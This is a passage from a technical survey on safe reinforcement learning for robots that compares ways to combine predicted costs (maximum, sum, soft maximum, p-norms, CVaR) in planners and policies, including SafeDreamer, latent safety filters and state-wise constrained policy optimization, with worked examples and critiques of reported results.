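*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* likewise constrains the planner's last predicted state to a set that a reachability value certifies as safe. Both designs use the rollout to check safety in the near future and the learned value to account for everything after it.

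### From safe policies to latent safety filters

A value that assumes the safest possible actions leads to a policy that always takes them, even when it could safely pursue the task instead. Yu and colleagues therefore used the recursion for a fixed policy and trained a single policy to maximize reward, subject to the worst future cost being at most zero from every feasible starting state. A second network sets the weight of the safety penalty for each state. Where no policy can meet the constraint, the weight rises to a fixed cap and safety dominates the training.

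The first test used a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration, and the learned feasible set closely matched the available numerical solution. In the second, a simulated drone had to stay between two heights while following a circle that extended beyond them. Over five runs, the trained policy learned to avoid violations and still followed the circle closely where the limits allowed. A policy with a limit on discounted total cost earned more reward but kept violating the height limits.

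This comparison favours the maximum, but the methods differ in the costs they receive as well as in how they combine them. In Yu and colleagues' setup, a violation adds exactly 1 to the total cost, while their own method receives the signed distance from the height limit. Part of the improvement could come from the signed distance, which shows how close the system is to the limit before any violation occurs.

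Their method also caused more violations early in training, because it explored the boundary of the feasible set. These violations are a serious drawback for a real robot. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that such methods need many samples, which are hard to collect safely when the number of attempts is limited.

A world model lets much of the trial and error take place in imagined futures, as with the latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A classifier marks some of the model's latent states as failures, and reinforcement learning then solves the discounted recursion inside the model's rollouts. In one experiment, each latent state has 544 numbers, far too many to solve the recursion exactly. The approach suits failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as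 the spills and toppling blocks that *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives as examples.

At runtime, a filter of this kind checks the action that another controller proposes. *When World Models Lie* describes a version with two learned parts, a value function and a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value. The designer sets a threshold on the value that determines when the safety policy takes over. The filter doesn't have to compare candidate plans, but its value function takes a latent state as input, so a planner with the same world model could also apply it to the last state of each rollout.

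Later filters keep the recursion but change how they define failure or which robots they apply to. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply an image of a situation to avoid, then treats latent states that are similar enough to the image as failures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes constraints in words, and *CrossSafe* (2026) aims to make one filter work across different robot bodies. All of them depend on the world model's imagined futures, both to learn the value and to use it.

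### Rewriting the maximum as a sum

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization, the 2023 method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps additive value learning and changes the costs. It trains a policy and is not a planner, but its way of handling the maximum is useful for planners too. The method stores the largest cost so far, M, as part of the state. At each step, it charges only the amount by which the new cost C exceeds M:

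increment = max(C − M, 0)

The first step is charged in full. In the four-step example, the increments work out as follows.

| Step | Cost C | M before the step | Increment | Increments still to come, including this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The increments add up to 0.9, the maximum cost. M has to be part of the state because the increment for a step depends on earlier costs. A cost of 0.3 adds nothing if the highest earlier cost was 0.9, but it adds 0.2 if the highest was 0.1.

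Yu and colleagues point out that, conversely, a constraint on the worst moment can enforce a limit on the total if the state contains the remaining safety budget. The system only has to ensure that the budget never falls below zero.

Zhao and colleagues do not discount the increments, since a discounted total would no longer equal the maximum. Without discounting, they need episodes of limited length, and standard results for endless, discounted tasks do not apply. They therefore prove a new bound on how much the expected maximum can rise when the policy changes slightly. Each training update uses this bound to keep the expected maximum within its limit. On one navigation task, the bound differed by about 0.001 from the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05.

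*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* presents this as the main advantage over reachability. The reachability value and the sum of the increments are equal at the start of a trajectory, but existing theory for sums can be used to bound the sum. According to the paper, no safe-learning method built on reachability was known to have comparable bounds.

Carrying M in the state also helps when the future is random. Suppose a state has a cost of 0.45 and the worst later cost is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9. The expected maximum is the average of 0.45 and 0.9, which is 0.675. A recursion that takes the larger of the present cost and the average worst later cost gives only 0.45, because both are 0.45. With M = 0.45 in the state, the further increment is equally likely to be 0 or 0.45, so its expected value is 0.225, and adding this to M gives 0.675. A planner could likewise add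 a learned estimate of the increments beyond the horizon to M, the maximum over its rollout.

The drawback is the surplus of zeros in the training data described earlier. Zhao and colleagues had to remove some of these zeros. They also tried repeating the non-zero examples, but the results were not promising. A network that predicts summed costs rarely has this problem, because its target reaches zero only after the last cost of the episode.

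### What the near-zero costs demonstrate

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on 14 combinations of simulated robots and obstacles, which they call test suites, and set the cost limit to zero. Each robot had to reach a goal. The cost of being in a hazard increased with the robot's depth inside it, and each step of contact with a pillar had a cost of 1. They compared the method with seven others that account for safety and one that ignores it. The table gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training for six of the suites.

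| Robot and obstacles | State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization | Lowest cost among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.143 | 0.294 |
| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0.004 | 0.070 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.259 | 0.426 |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| Two-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.055 | 0.128 |

The method had the lowest cost per step in all 14 suites and the lowest cost per episode in 12. In the other two, both drone tasks, a method that corrects each unsafe action had a lower cost per episode. Rewards were mostly similar across methods, but with eight pillars the new method had the lowest reward.

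The costs described as "near zero" vary widely. Each step of pillar contact adds 1 to the cost, so 0.004 is about one step of contact per 250 episodes, and 0.259 is about one step per four episodes. These figures are averages over only two training runs.

The humanoid's low cost per step but high cost per episode fits the design of the increments, which don't discourage long exposure. Once a robot has reached a certain depth in a hazard, the increment is zero for every further step at that depth or less.

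Zhao and colleagues say that most of the other methods did worse because they rely on discounted total cost. But the two constraints are the same when the limit is zero, so the experiments show only that this training method came closer to a goal that the methods shared.

The new method's undiscounted increments, different bound on each update and rebalanced training data could explain why. The strength of the safety penalty also matters. When Zhao and colleagues increased it in one competing method, that method's costs fell considerably, but its reward improved much more slowly. A cleaner test would keep the training algorithm fixed and change only the aggregation, with a limit above zero so that the two constraints differ.

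*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also aims for lasting safety, but learns from a discounted sum of costs rather than a maximum. It proves that this sum is zero exactly when the policy stays safe from then on. It argues that the sum gives a better learning signal than the ones used in earlier reachability methods because it reflects both how severe violations are and how often they occur. So even researchers who want no violations at all disagree about whether a maximum or a sum is easier to learn from.

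### From an average to a high probability

Because State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization limits only the expected maximum, Zhao and colleagues accept that violations remain possible in deployment and recommend a separate safety monitor for critical uses. The 2024 extension, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, adds the variance of the maximum cost to the limit:

mean + k × variance ≤ w

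Here w is the accepted level and k is a number that the designer chooses. A general inequality turns this into a statement about probability. For any random quantity with variance σ², the chance of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting t = kσ² gives 1/(1 + k²σ²). If the variance is never below some positive number ψ, then the maximum cost stays within w with a probability of at least

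1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1)

Suppose ψ is 0.01 and the designer wants a probability of 95%. Then k must be about 44. If the actual variance is also 0.01, the variance term is 0.44, so the mean can be no higher than 0.06 under a threshold of 0.5. The rule is this strict because it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance, including those with a few extremely high costs. Conditional value-at-risk would measure those worst cases directly.

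The variance arises because trajectories from the same starting state can turn out differently and because some starting states are more dangerous than others. The extension bounds both sources, but its guarantee applies to the mixture of starting states, not to each one separately. A policy could therefore satisfy a 95% guarantee while failing every time from one starting state in twenty.

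## The case for adding predicted costs up

Some harms build up over time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car driving to a charging station. The energy it uses at each step must add up to less than its battery holds. The car can run out of charge without ever drawing much power at once, so limiting its peak consumption would not prevent this.

Duration also matters for many harms that don't involve draining a resource such as a battery. A robot may be unharmed after brushing the edge of a hot surface for one step but damaged after resting there for ten. If the cost is the probability of a collision, each extra step in the wrong lane adds to the risk.

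### What the maximum ignores

Suppose a robot has slid so deep into a hazard region that its next step will have a cost of at least 0.8 whatever it does. In one ten-step plan it drives straight out, with costs of 0.8 and 0.4 followed by eight zeros. In the other it stays where it is, at a cost of 0.8 per step.

| Plan | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Stay | 0.8 | 8.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the maximum rejects both plans, and a threshold of 0.9 admits both. At 0.9 the planner chooses by reward, so the robot stays in the hazard if there is more reward there. A penalty on the maximum doesn't help either, because both plans get the same penalty.

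Replanning does not fix this. If the robot stays for one step, it is as deep in the hazard as before and has the same two plans to choose from, so it can stay again each time it replans.

When a high predicted cost at one step is unavoidable, a planner that uses the maximum doesn't penalize costs at other steps unless they exceed that peak. The higher the unavoidable peak, the more additional danger the planner can accept without raising the maximum. Zhao and colleagues' humanoid had a high cost per episode, which fits this pattern.

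A planner that sums the costs ranks leaving well ahead of the long stay. It also gets a signal from every step, because each step that a new plan cuts from the long stay lowers the total by 0.8.

### Budgets and value learning

The sum is also the quantity that a CMDP limits and that most safe-learning benchmarks report. Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, has episodes of 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is a total cost of 25. With a binary cost, a robot may therefore break the rule in 2.5% of its steps. If the designer really accepts 25 violations, a planner that rejects every plan with a predicted violation is too strict, because it gives up reward that the limit would allow it to collect.

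*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) points out that a limit on the total cost also applies at every step. When no cost is negative, the running total can never fall, so once it goes over the budget it stays over.

Sums also suit standard value learning. A designer can copy the network that learns the value of future reward and train it on costs instead, without a running maximum or a special recursion. Summed costs can still be hard to learn. In Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer experiments, violations were so rare and unevenly spread that training the cost network required extra techniques, such as compressing large values with a logarithm.

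### How SafeDreamer sorts plans

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, an agent that learns mostly from futures imagined by its world model. One version, called online safety-reward planning, compares candidate plans before every action. It samples 500 plans of 15 steps each and calculates for each one

estimated episode cost = (c(1) + γc(2) + … + γ¹⁴c(15)) × L / 15

where L is the length of an episode. This is roughly what the whole episode would cost if the rest of it went like the next 15 steps. The planner compares the estimate with the limit for an episode.

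The planner then searches with the constrained cross-entropy method described earlier. If fewer than a set number of plans are below the limit, it ranks the whole batch by estimated cost. Otherwise, it ranks only the plans below the limit, by predicted reward. It repeats this for six rounds.

At the end, it draws one plan from the final distribution and executes its first action. The published algorithm does not check this plan against the limit, so the limit guides the search but cannot reject the final plan the way the gate in Risk-Triggered Search can.

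Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 instead of the usual 25. If L is 1,000, as in their test episodes, the discounted costs of a 15-step plan can then add up to at most 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03. The discount factor is 0.997, so even the last step counts almost in full, and a single predicted cost of 0.05 anywhere in the plan puts it over the limit. The usual limit of 25 would allow a sum of up to 0.375, which is still too low for a plan with one certain violation. A clearly predicted violation therefore rules out a plan even if every other step is safe. But many harmless steps can also add up to the limit, because an average cost of 0.002 per step is enough.

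They chose a limit above zero because their networks predict slightly positive costs even in completely safe states.

The cost estimate stops at the fifteenth step. SafeDreamer also has a network that predicts long-term cost, but the designers leave it out of the test to avoid its errors. A second version of the planner uses this prediction as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward of each plan that passes the test. The multiple rises when the cost of real episodes is too high. On a navigation task with many obstacles, this version tended to be more cautious than the first.

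A third version trains a policy on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for discounted total cost, instead of comparing plans at run time. Most of the paper's headline results come from this version. On five camera-based tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower cost. In a car-racing game with a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids, its average cost per episode was 0.04, compared with 580.1 for DreamerV3, which ignores cost, and its reward was 1.5% lower. On a simulated Formula One track, the cost fell from 56.36 to 0.43, but the reward fell by about a fifth.

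These results show that an agent can learn from summed costs and still end up with almost no violations. No version used a maximum, so we can't conclude that a maximum would have done worse.

Online planning earned more reward than the trained policy on a task with moving obstacles, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its up-to-date predictions. On a task where the robot has to push a box, it struggled to find the quickest technique, which is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. A planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model, again with 15-step plans, had trouble staying safe among the moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues blame the short horizon and the lack of a long-term cost estimate. A sum of costs over the horizon leaves out any danger beyond it, as a maximum does.

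### How Nightmare Dreamer switches policies

Oseni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nightmare Dreamer*, use a sum to switch between two trained policies. The control policy seeks reward, and the safe policy tries to keep costs low. Before each action, the world model predicts what would happen if the control policy stayed in charge for the next H steps. The planner then calculates

total = current cost + c(1) + c(2) + … + c(H)

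with no discount. If the total is above a budget, the safe policy chooses the next action; otherwise, the control policy does. The 2025 workshop version of *Nightmare Dreamer* has the same rule.

This takes less computation than SafeDreamer's search because it needs only one rollout per decision. But the rollout covers only the control policy. The planner switches to the safe policy without predicting what that policy will do, so it has no estimate of whether the switch makes things better.

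Safety here depends on the safe policy's training, which penalizes discounted total cost and favours actions that resemble the control policy's. A discriminator network judges the resemblance. Favouring similar actions is meant to keep the robot working on its task after the switch instead of stopping.

In the tests, a robot earned reward by moving in a circle, and each step outside a boundary had a cost of 1, so the budget limited how many steps the robot could spend outside. Under a budget of 2, the control policy could keep going if the model predicted one or two steps outside, but not three. A maximum with a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the switch if the model predicted even one step outside.

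Oseni and colleagues report almost no violations for two simulated robots after a million steps of interaction. The comparison methods had ten million steps, but none used a world model. The faster learning could come from the world model alone, and the experiment didn't test another way of combining predicted costs. It also covered only the easiest of three circle tasks.

### Making a sum strict

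The usual objection to the sum is that low costs at some steps can offset a high cost at another. A designer can prevent this by changing the costs before adding them. *FISAR* (2020) notes that a rule for individual steps becomes a limit on a total if the designer uses a binary cost, a finite horizon and no discount. If that limit is zero, any plan with a violation fails.

The same idea works for graded costs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) counts only the amount by which a cost exceeds the accepted level w:

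excess = max(c − w, 0)

The excesses add up to zero exactly when every step's cost is at most w, so limiting their sum to zero enforces this per-step limit, which a limit on the summed raw costs could not do. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses the same construction for average costs, so that a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one.

Summing the excesses also keeps the information about duration. With w = 0.3, the plan to leave the hazard has an excess of 0.5 at its first step and 0.1 at its second, for a total of 0.6. The plan to stay has a total of 5.0. Both plans fail, as they would under a threshold of 0.3 on the maximum, but the planner can now rank leaving above staying.

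### A penalty large enough to rule out violations

Another approach keeps reward and cost in one sum and makes the penalty so large that no amount of reward can make up for a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large the penalty must be. Its method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, trains a policy on short rollouts from a learned model.

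The engineer specifies which states count as violations. Thomas and colleagues call a state "irrecoverable" when a violation has not happened yet but has become unavoidable. They assume that the violation follows within H* steps of entering such a state, whatever the robot does. For a car, H* is at most the time it takes to brake to a halt.

They also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that after a violation the robot stays in the unsafe state forever and receives a reward of −C at every step.

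Let the ordinary reward per step lie between r_min and r_max. The best possible outcome of an unsafe action is to collect r_max for H* steps and then −C forever, which gives a discounted total of

[r_max(1 − γᴴ*) − Cγᴴ*] / (1 − γ)

The worst outcome of staying safe is r_min forever, or r_min / (1 − γ). The best unsafe outcome is worse than the worst safe one if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ* − r_max

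An optimal policy then always takes a safe action if one exists. The required penalty grows with the horizon in the exponent because, when failure takes longer to arrive, the robot collects more reward first and the discount shrinks the penalty that follows. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Longest delay before the violation, H* | C must exceed |
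|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 |
| 500 steps | 151 |

The first value looks small because the penalty applies at every step after the violation and the robot receives no further reward. If the robot could continue as normal after a violation, a single penalty for a violation ten steps ahead would have to exceed about 111 to outweigh a lifetime of higher rewards. A penalty large enough to deter violations in one task may therefore be too small in another where episodes continue after an accident.

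The argument so far assumes that the robot can predict the consequences of its actions perfectly. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues replace the single predicted state with a set of possible next states that must always contain the true one. The planner values each action by the worst state in its set. If this pessimistic value is at least r_min / (1 − γ) for some action, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. Far from the training data, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and then safety is not guaranteed.

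The tested algorithm is less strict than the theory. It averages over several learned models because taking the worst one made the robot explore too little. It also predicts only ten steps ahead. Ideally the rollouts would be longer than H*, but H* is unknown and prediction errors grow with every step.

On four simulated walking and running robots, the method earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several methods without a world model, and had far fewer violations. Raising C reduced violations further, but the robots learned their tasks more slowly.

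The penalty argument is harder to extend to a world with chance events, because even a safe action might lead to a violation, so a higher C lowers the value of safe actions too. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a safe action leads to a violation with probability below p, and a risky action does so within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C works only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they state that q cannot be greater than p, so no penalty meets the condition as written. The approach would need a clear gap between the risks of safe and risky actions.

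### Why a budget needs a memory

A planner that adds up costs only over its horizon starts from zero at every decision. Suppose it allows a total cost of 1 in any ten steps. A robot could commit one violation every ten steps without exceeding the limit, and have 100 violations after 1,000 steps, four times the usual budget. SafeDreamer scales the total to the length of an episode, which makes the limit much tighter, but it also leaves out the cost the robot has already incurred.

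Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, use a small example to show why a policy needs to account for the past. An agent spends each of ten steps in one of two states, and each step in the second state costs 1. The budget is 5. The best course is to spend five steps in the second state and then leave. A policy that sees only the current state can't do this, because the state looks the same on the fifth visit as on the sixth.

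An agent without a memory could choose at random. If it has a one-half probability of being in the costly state at each step, independently of the other steps, its expected cost is 5. This satisfies a CMDP, which limits only the average cost, but the agent exceeds 5 in about 38% of episodes. A budget that must hold in every episode requires the agent to keep track of the cost it has already incurred.

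Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at the full budget d and changes after each step:

remaining budget = (previous remaining budget − cost) / γ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and this is subtraction. With discounting, later costs count for less, so the same remaining budget covers more of them. Once the budget falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty, which the working algorithm replaces with a large finite number. Sootla and colleagues prove that the standard rule for value learning still holds for the enlarged state when the penalty is finite. Most existing algorithms, including planners with learned models, can then use the enlarged state without modification, and a policy trained with one budget can also work with others.

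The extra variable makes learning harder because, as *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) notes, the agent has to learn what is safe for each possible remaining budget. In Mhamed and Gu's example, the number of states grows from 2 to 20.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a different criticism of Sauté RL, that it treats all violations as equally bad, so an agent that has exceeded its budget may learn little about how to do better. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) replace the infinite penalty with one that grows with the square of the excess when the excess is small and in proportion to it when it is larger, which keeps the penalty for any single step bounded. Their method no longer aims to never exceed the budget, but an agent that does exceed it still has a reason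 to limit the excess.

A planner can account for past costs without any of this training by subtracting them from the budget before each decision. It also has to leave some of the budget for later steps. If a robot has used 20 of its 25 units by step 100, a ten-step plan with a predicted total of 3 is within the budget, but it leaves only 2 units for the remaining 890 steps.

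## The case for measures between the maximum and the sum

The maximum gives the same score to a robot that drives out of a hazard and one that stays in it, while the sum can rate one severe moment as safer than ten mild ones. Several measures avoid both faults by giving the most weight to the worst moment and some weight to the others.

If the world model predicts several possible futures for the same plan, the designer must also choose how to combine costs across those futures. The predicted costs form a table with a row for each future and a column for each step. One rule combines the costs over time, along each row, and a second rule combines the results across the uncertain outcomes. Each rule can be an average, a worst case or something in between.

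### The soft maximum

The log-sum-exp function, or soft maximum, replaces each cost with an exponential, adds the exponentials up and takes the logarithm of the total:

soft maximum = ln[exp(βc(1)) + exp(βc(2)) + … + exp(βc(H))] / β

The positive number β sets the sharpness. With β = 10, a cost of 0.9 contributes about 8,100 to the total in brackets and a cost of 0 contributes 1, so the largest cost dominates.

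Let M be the largest cost. The total is at least exp(βM), because that is one of its terms and the others are positive. It is at most H × exp(βM), because none of the H terms is larger than exp(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

M ≤ soft maximum ≤ M + ln(H)/β

For ten steps and β = 10, the soft maximum is therefore at most 0.23 above the true maximum. The steady plan reaches this limit because its costs are all equal, so it scores 0.43 instead of 0.2. The spike plan scores 0.9001.

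A plan that passes a threshold on the soft maximum also passes it on the true maximum, but the reverse is not always true. At a threshold of 0.3, the soft maximum rejects the steady plan, although none of its steps has a cost above 0.2. Even ten steps with zero cost score 0.23. Raising β to 46 reduces the most by which the soft maximum can exceed the true maximum to 0.05, but then steps other than the one with the highest cost hardly affect the score.

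The soft maximum is strict, but it accounts for how long a hazard lasts. The plan to leave the hazard had costs of 0.8 and 0.4 followed by zeros, and the plan to stay had a cost of 0.8 at every step. With β = 10 they score 0.80 and 1.03, so only the plan to leave stays below a threshold of 0.9. Every step also affects the score slightly, which helps a search as the smoothed average does in Risk-Triggered Search.

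The choice of β can change which plan ranks higher. With β = 1, the steady plan scores 2.50 and the spike plan 2.44, so the soft maximum ranks the spike plan as better, as the sum does. The ranking reverses just below β = 2. The right β also depends on the units. If an engineer switches the penetration measurement from metres to centimetres, every cost becomes 100 times larger and β must be 100 times smaller.

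### Powers and worst steps

A p-norm raises each cost to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root:

p-norm = [c(1)ᵖ + c(2)ᵖ + … + c(H)ᵖ]^(1/p)

The p-norm of the predicted costs equals their sum when p = 1 and approaches their maximum as p grows. For a plan of H steps, it exceeds the maximum by at most a factor of H^(1/p), which is about 1.26 for ten steps and p = 10. Because the excess scales with the costs, a plan with no cost scores zero, and changing the units doesn't change the ranking of plans. The costs must not be negative, because with p = 2, a clearance entered as −2 would count as much as a danger of 2.

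The power p also determines how many mild steps weigh as much as one severe step. One step at 0.9 weighs as much as 4.5 steps at 0.2 when p = 1, about 20 when p = 2, and about 91 when p = 3. Under the maximum, no number of steps at 0.2 weighs as much as one at 0.9.

A third option is to average a plan's k worst steps. This equals the maximum when k is 1 and the plain average when k is H. The plain average ranks plans of equal length as the sum does. The measure never exceeds the maximum, so a gate that uses it can admit a step above the threshold. With k = 3 and a threshold of 0.3, the spike plan just passes, because 0.9 divided by 3 is 0.3. If the costs are signed, safe steps can also cancel a collision unless k is 1.

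| Measure | Steady plan | Spike plan | Plan with the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.90 | Spike |
| Soft maximum, β = 1 | 2.50 | 2.44 | Spike |
| Soft maximum, β = 10 | 0.43 | 0.90 | Steady |
| p-norm, p = 2 | 0.63 | 0.90 | Steady |
| p-norm, p = 10 | 0.25 | 0.90 | Steady |
| Average of the 5 worst steps | 0.20 | 0.18 | Spike |
| Average of the 3 worst steps | 0.20 | 0.30 | Steady |
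| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.90 | Steady |

For a gate on a permanent harm, the soft maximum and the p-norm are safer than the worst-k average because their only error is to reject too many plans.

### The worst share of outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the worst fraction of possible outcomes, much as the worst-k average takes the k worst time steps. Suppose a world model predicts ten equally likely futures for a plan. The highest cost is 0.1 in seven of them, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in the other three. The mean is 0.24. The CVaR at 20% is the average of the two worst, 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.7. At 10% it is the worst case, 0.9, and at 100% it is the mean. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe this as "a tunable balance between worst-case and risk-neutral perspectives".

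The general definition also covers fractions that don't correspond to a whole number of outcomes. For an uncertain cost Y and a worst fraction α,

CVaR = the smallest value, over all numbers s, of s + (mean of max(Y − s, 0)) / α

In the example, s = 0.3 gives the smallest value. Two futures exceed 0.3, by 0.2 and 0.6, so the mean excess over all ten is 0.08, and the value is 0.3 + 0.08/0.2 = 0.7.

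A simpler measure, value-at-risk, gives only the cost at which the worst fraction begins, here 0.3. If the cost of the worst future were 5 instead of 0.9, the value-at-risk would still be 0.3, while the CVaR would rise to 2.75. Variance does not distinguish between rare outcomes that are unusually bad and those that are unusually good, as Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues point out in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021). The variance term in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* has this weakness.

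Some planners apply CVaR again at every step, to the present cost plus the risk of everything that follows. This iterated CVaR can be far more pessimistic than the CVaR of the total cost. For ten steps, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a cost of 1, the expected total is 1 and the CVaR of the total at 10% is about 2.85. The iterated CVaR, also at 10%, is 10, which is the total when the cost occurs at every step. The probability of that is one in ten billion.

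### Averaging before or after the maximum

When a planner averages over futures and takes a maximum over time, the order of the two operations matters. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and a cost of 1 falls at step 3 in one and at step 7 in the other.

| | Step 3 | Step 7 | Other steps | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

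A planner gets 0.5 if it averages its samples at each step before taking the maximum, and 1 if it takes the maximum of each future before averaging. A gate with a threshold of 0.6 would admit the plan in the first case, although the plan is certain to incur a cost of 1.

Averaging predicted costs over futures before taking the maximum can understate the expected maximum cost but never overstate it. In each future, the maximum is at least as large as the cost at any given step. The average maximum is therefore at least as large as the average cost at every step, including the step where that average is highest.

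Softening the maximum helps only slightly. With ten steps and β = 10, the soft maximum of the averaged costs is 0.57, but the average of the two soft maxima is 1.00. The sum is 1 whether the costs are averaged before or after summing, which is a practical advantage for a planner whose cost network has learned only averages.

The averaging can also happen earlier, inside the world model. A network that predicts one future state by minimizing squared error learns the mean of the possible states. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, where the mean path goes straight through the obstacle. A rare failure can also vanish from the mean prediction, which is more dangerous because no later rule can recover it.

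MDN-VJEPA instead predicts several distinct futures with probabilities and picks one for the whole horizon. If it picked a new one at each step, it could join the start of a left-hand path to the end of a right-hand one. This would distort a maximum even when the prediction for each step is correct. In the two-future example, independent picks would give a cost of 1 at both steps a quarter of the time and at neither step another quarter. The average cost per step would still be right, but the average maximum would fall from 1 to 0.75.

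Replacing the average with CVaR does not fully remove the problem if the planner computes CVaR separately for each step. In the earlier example, where a spike of 0.9 could fall at any of ten steps, the CVaR at 20% is 0.45 for each step, so the maximum over the steps is also 0.45. The CVaR of the whole plan's maximum, however, is 0.9. Chapman and colleagues also distinguish the risk of a whole trajectory from the risk of each of its states, and they define safety by the risk of the whole trajectory.

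### Tail risk at each step

The planner in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* computes the CVaR of each step's cost over the states it might be in, which it represents with 200 weighted guesses. It adds these values across steps, discounting later ones, and takes the expected total over the observations it might make.

Because only the cost changes, an existing planner for expected costs can use this objective without a new search algorithm. Iterated CVaR does need a new algorithm. It uses the average cost for the present state and applies CVaR to what the robot might believe next. The bound on its estimation error grows by a factor of 1/α at each step, so with α = 0.1 it grows ten-billion-fold over ten steps. In the immediate-cost version, 1/α enters the error bound only once.

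The immediate-cost version misses risks that the robot will recognize before it incurs their cost. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a gust that the robot will see coming but cannot avoid, at a cost of 1. When the gust arrives, the robot is certain about its state, so the CVaR of the immediate cost is 1, and without a gust it is 0. The expected value of these CVaRs is 0.1, whereas the CVaR over whole futures at 10% is 1. If the robot always knows its state, the objective is the ordinary expected total.

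The experiments cover four simulated tasks. In the navigation task, hitting an obstacle costs 400 with probability 0.1. In the second task, the robot pushes an object past an obstacle that costs 50 with probability 0.1. In the third, a pursuit task, each step in either of two danger areas gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so minimizing expected cost alone gives a planner no incentive to avoid these areas. In the fourth, a version of Pac-Man, touching a ghost costs 100 with probability 0.2.

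The study modified two tree-search planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, and ran each in three versions for 500 episodes per task, with α = 0.1. The table gives the average number of dangerous encounters, such as collisions or steps in a danger area, per episode.

| Task | Base planner | Expected cost | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
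| Navigation | POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing | PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
| Pushing | POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pursuit | PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| Pursuit | POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man | PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The immediate-cost version had fewer dangerous encounters than the expected-cost version in all eight comparisons. It beat iterated CVaR in six. The exceptions are POMCPOW on navigation and on pursuit, and the pursuit difference is within the margin of error.

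These counts are better evidence than the study's main score, the discounted total of the CVaR costs. The new planners minimize that quantity, each planner calculates it from its own beliefs, and the study tuned all six planners to reduce it. The study also claims that its planners had the best results in the worst tenth of episodes on every task, but its figures support this only for pushing. On the other three tasks, the iterated version of POMCPOW did slightly better.

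On the navigation task, the cautious planner even had the better average return. POMCPOW averaged −23.3 with the new cost and −104.1 with the expected cost. A perfect search for the lowest expected cost would have had the better average, because that is the quantity it minimizes, so part of the improvement must come from imperfect search. One possible reason is that a short search can more easily detect a penalty of 400 at full weight than the same penalty averaged down to 40.

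In the pushing task, the robot has to push the object close to the obstacle, and the immediate-cost planners often made a detour or gave up. They reached the goal in 27% and 33% of episodes, compared with 64% and 68% for expected cost and 59% and 71% for iterated CVaR. Dividing collisions by successes gives 5.0 collisions per completed push for POMCPOW with the immediate cost and 3.1 with iterated CVaR. The study attributes the lower success rates to the strict choice of α and suggests that intermediate values would trade some safety for more completed pushes.

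### Randomness in the world and ignorance in the model

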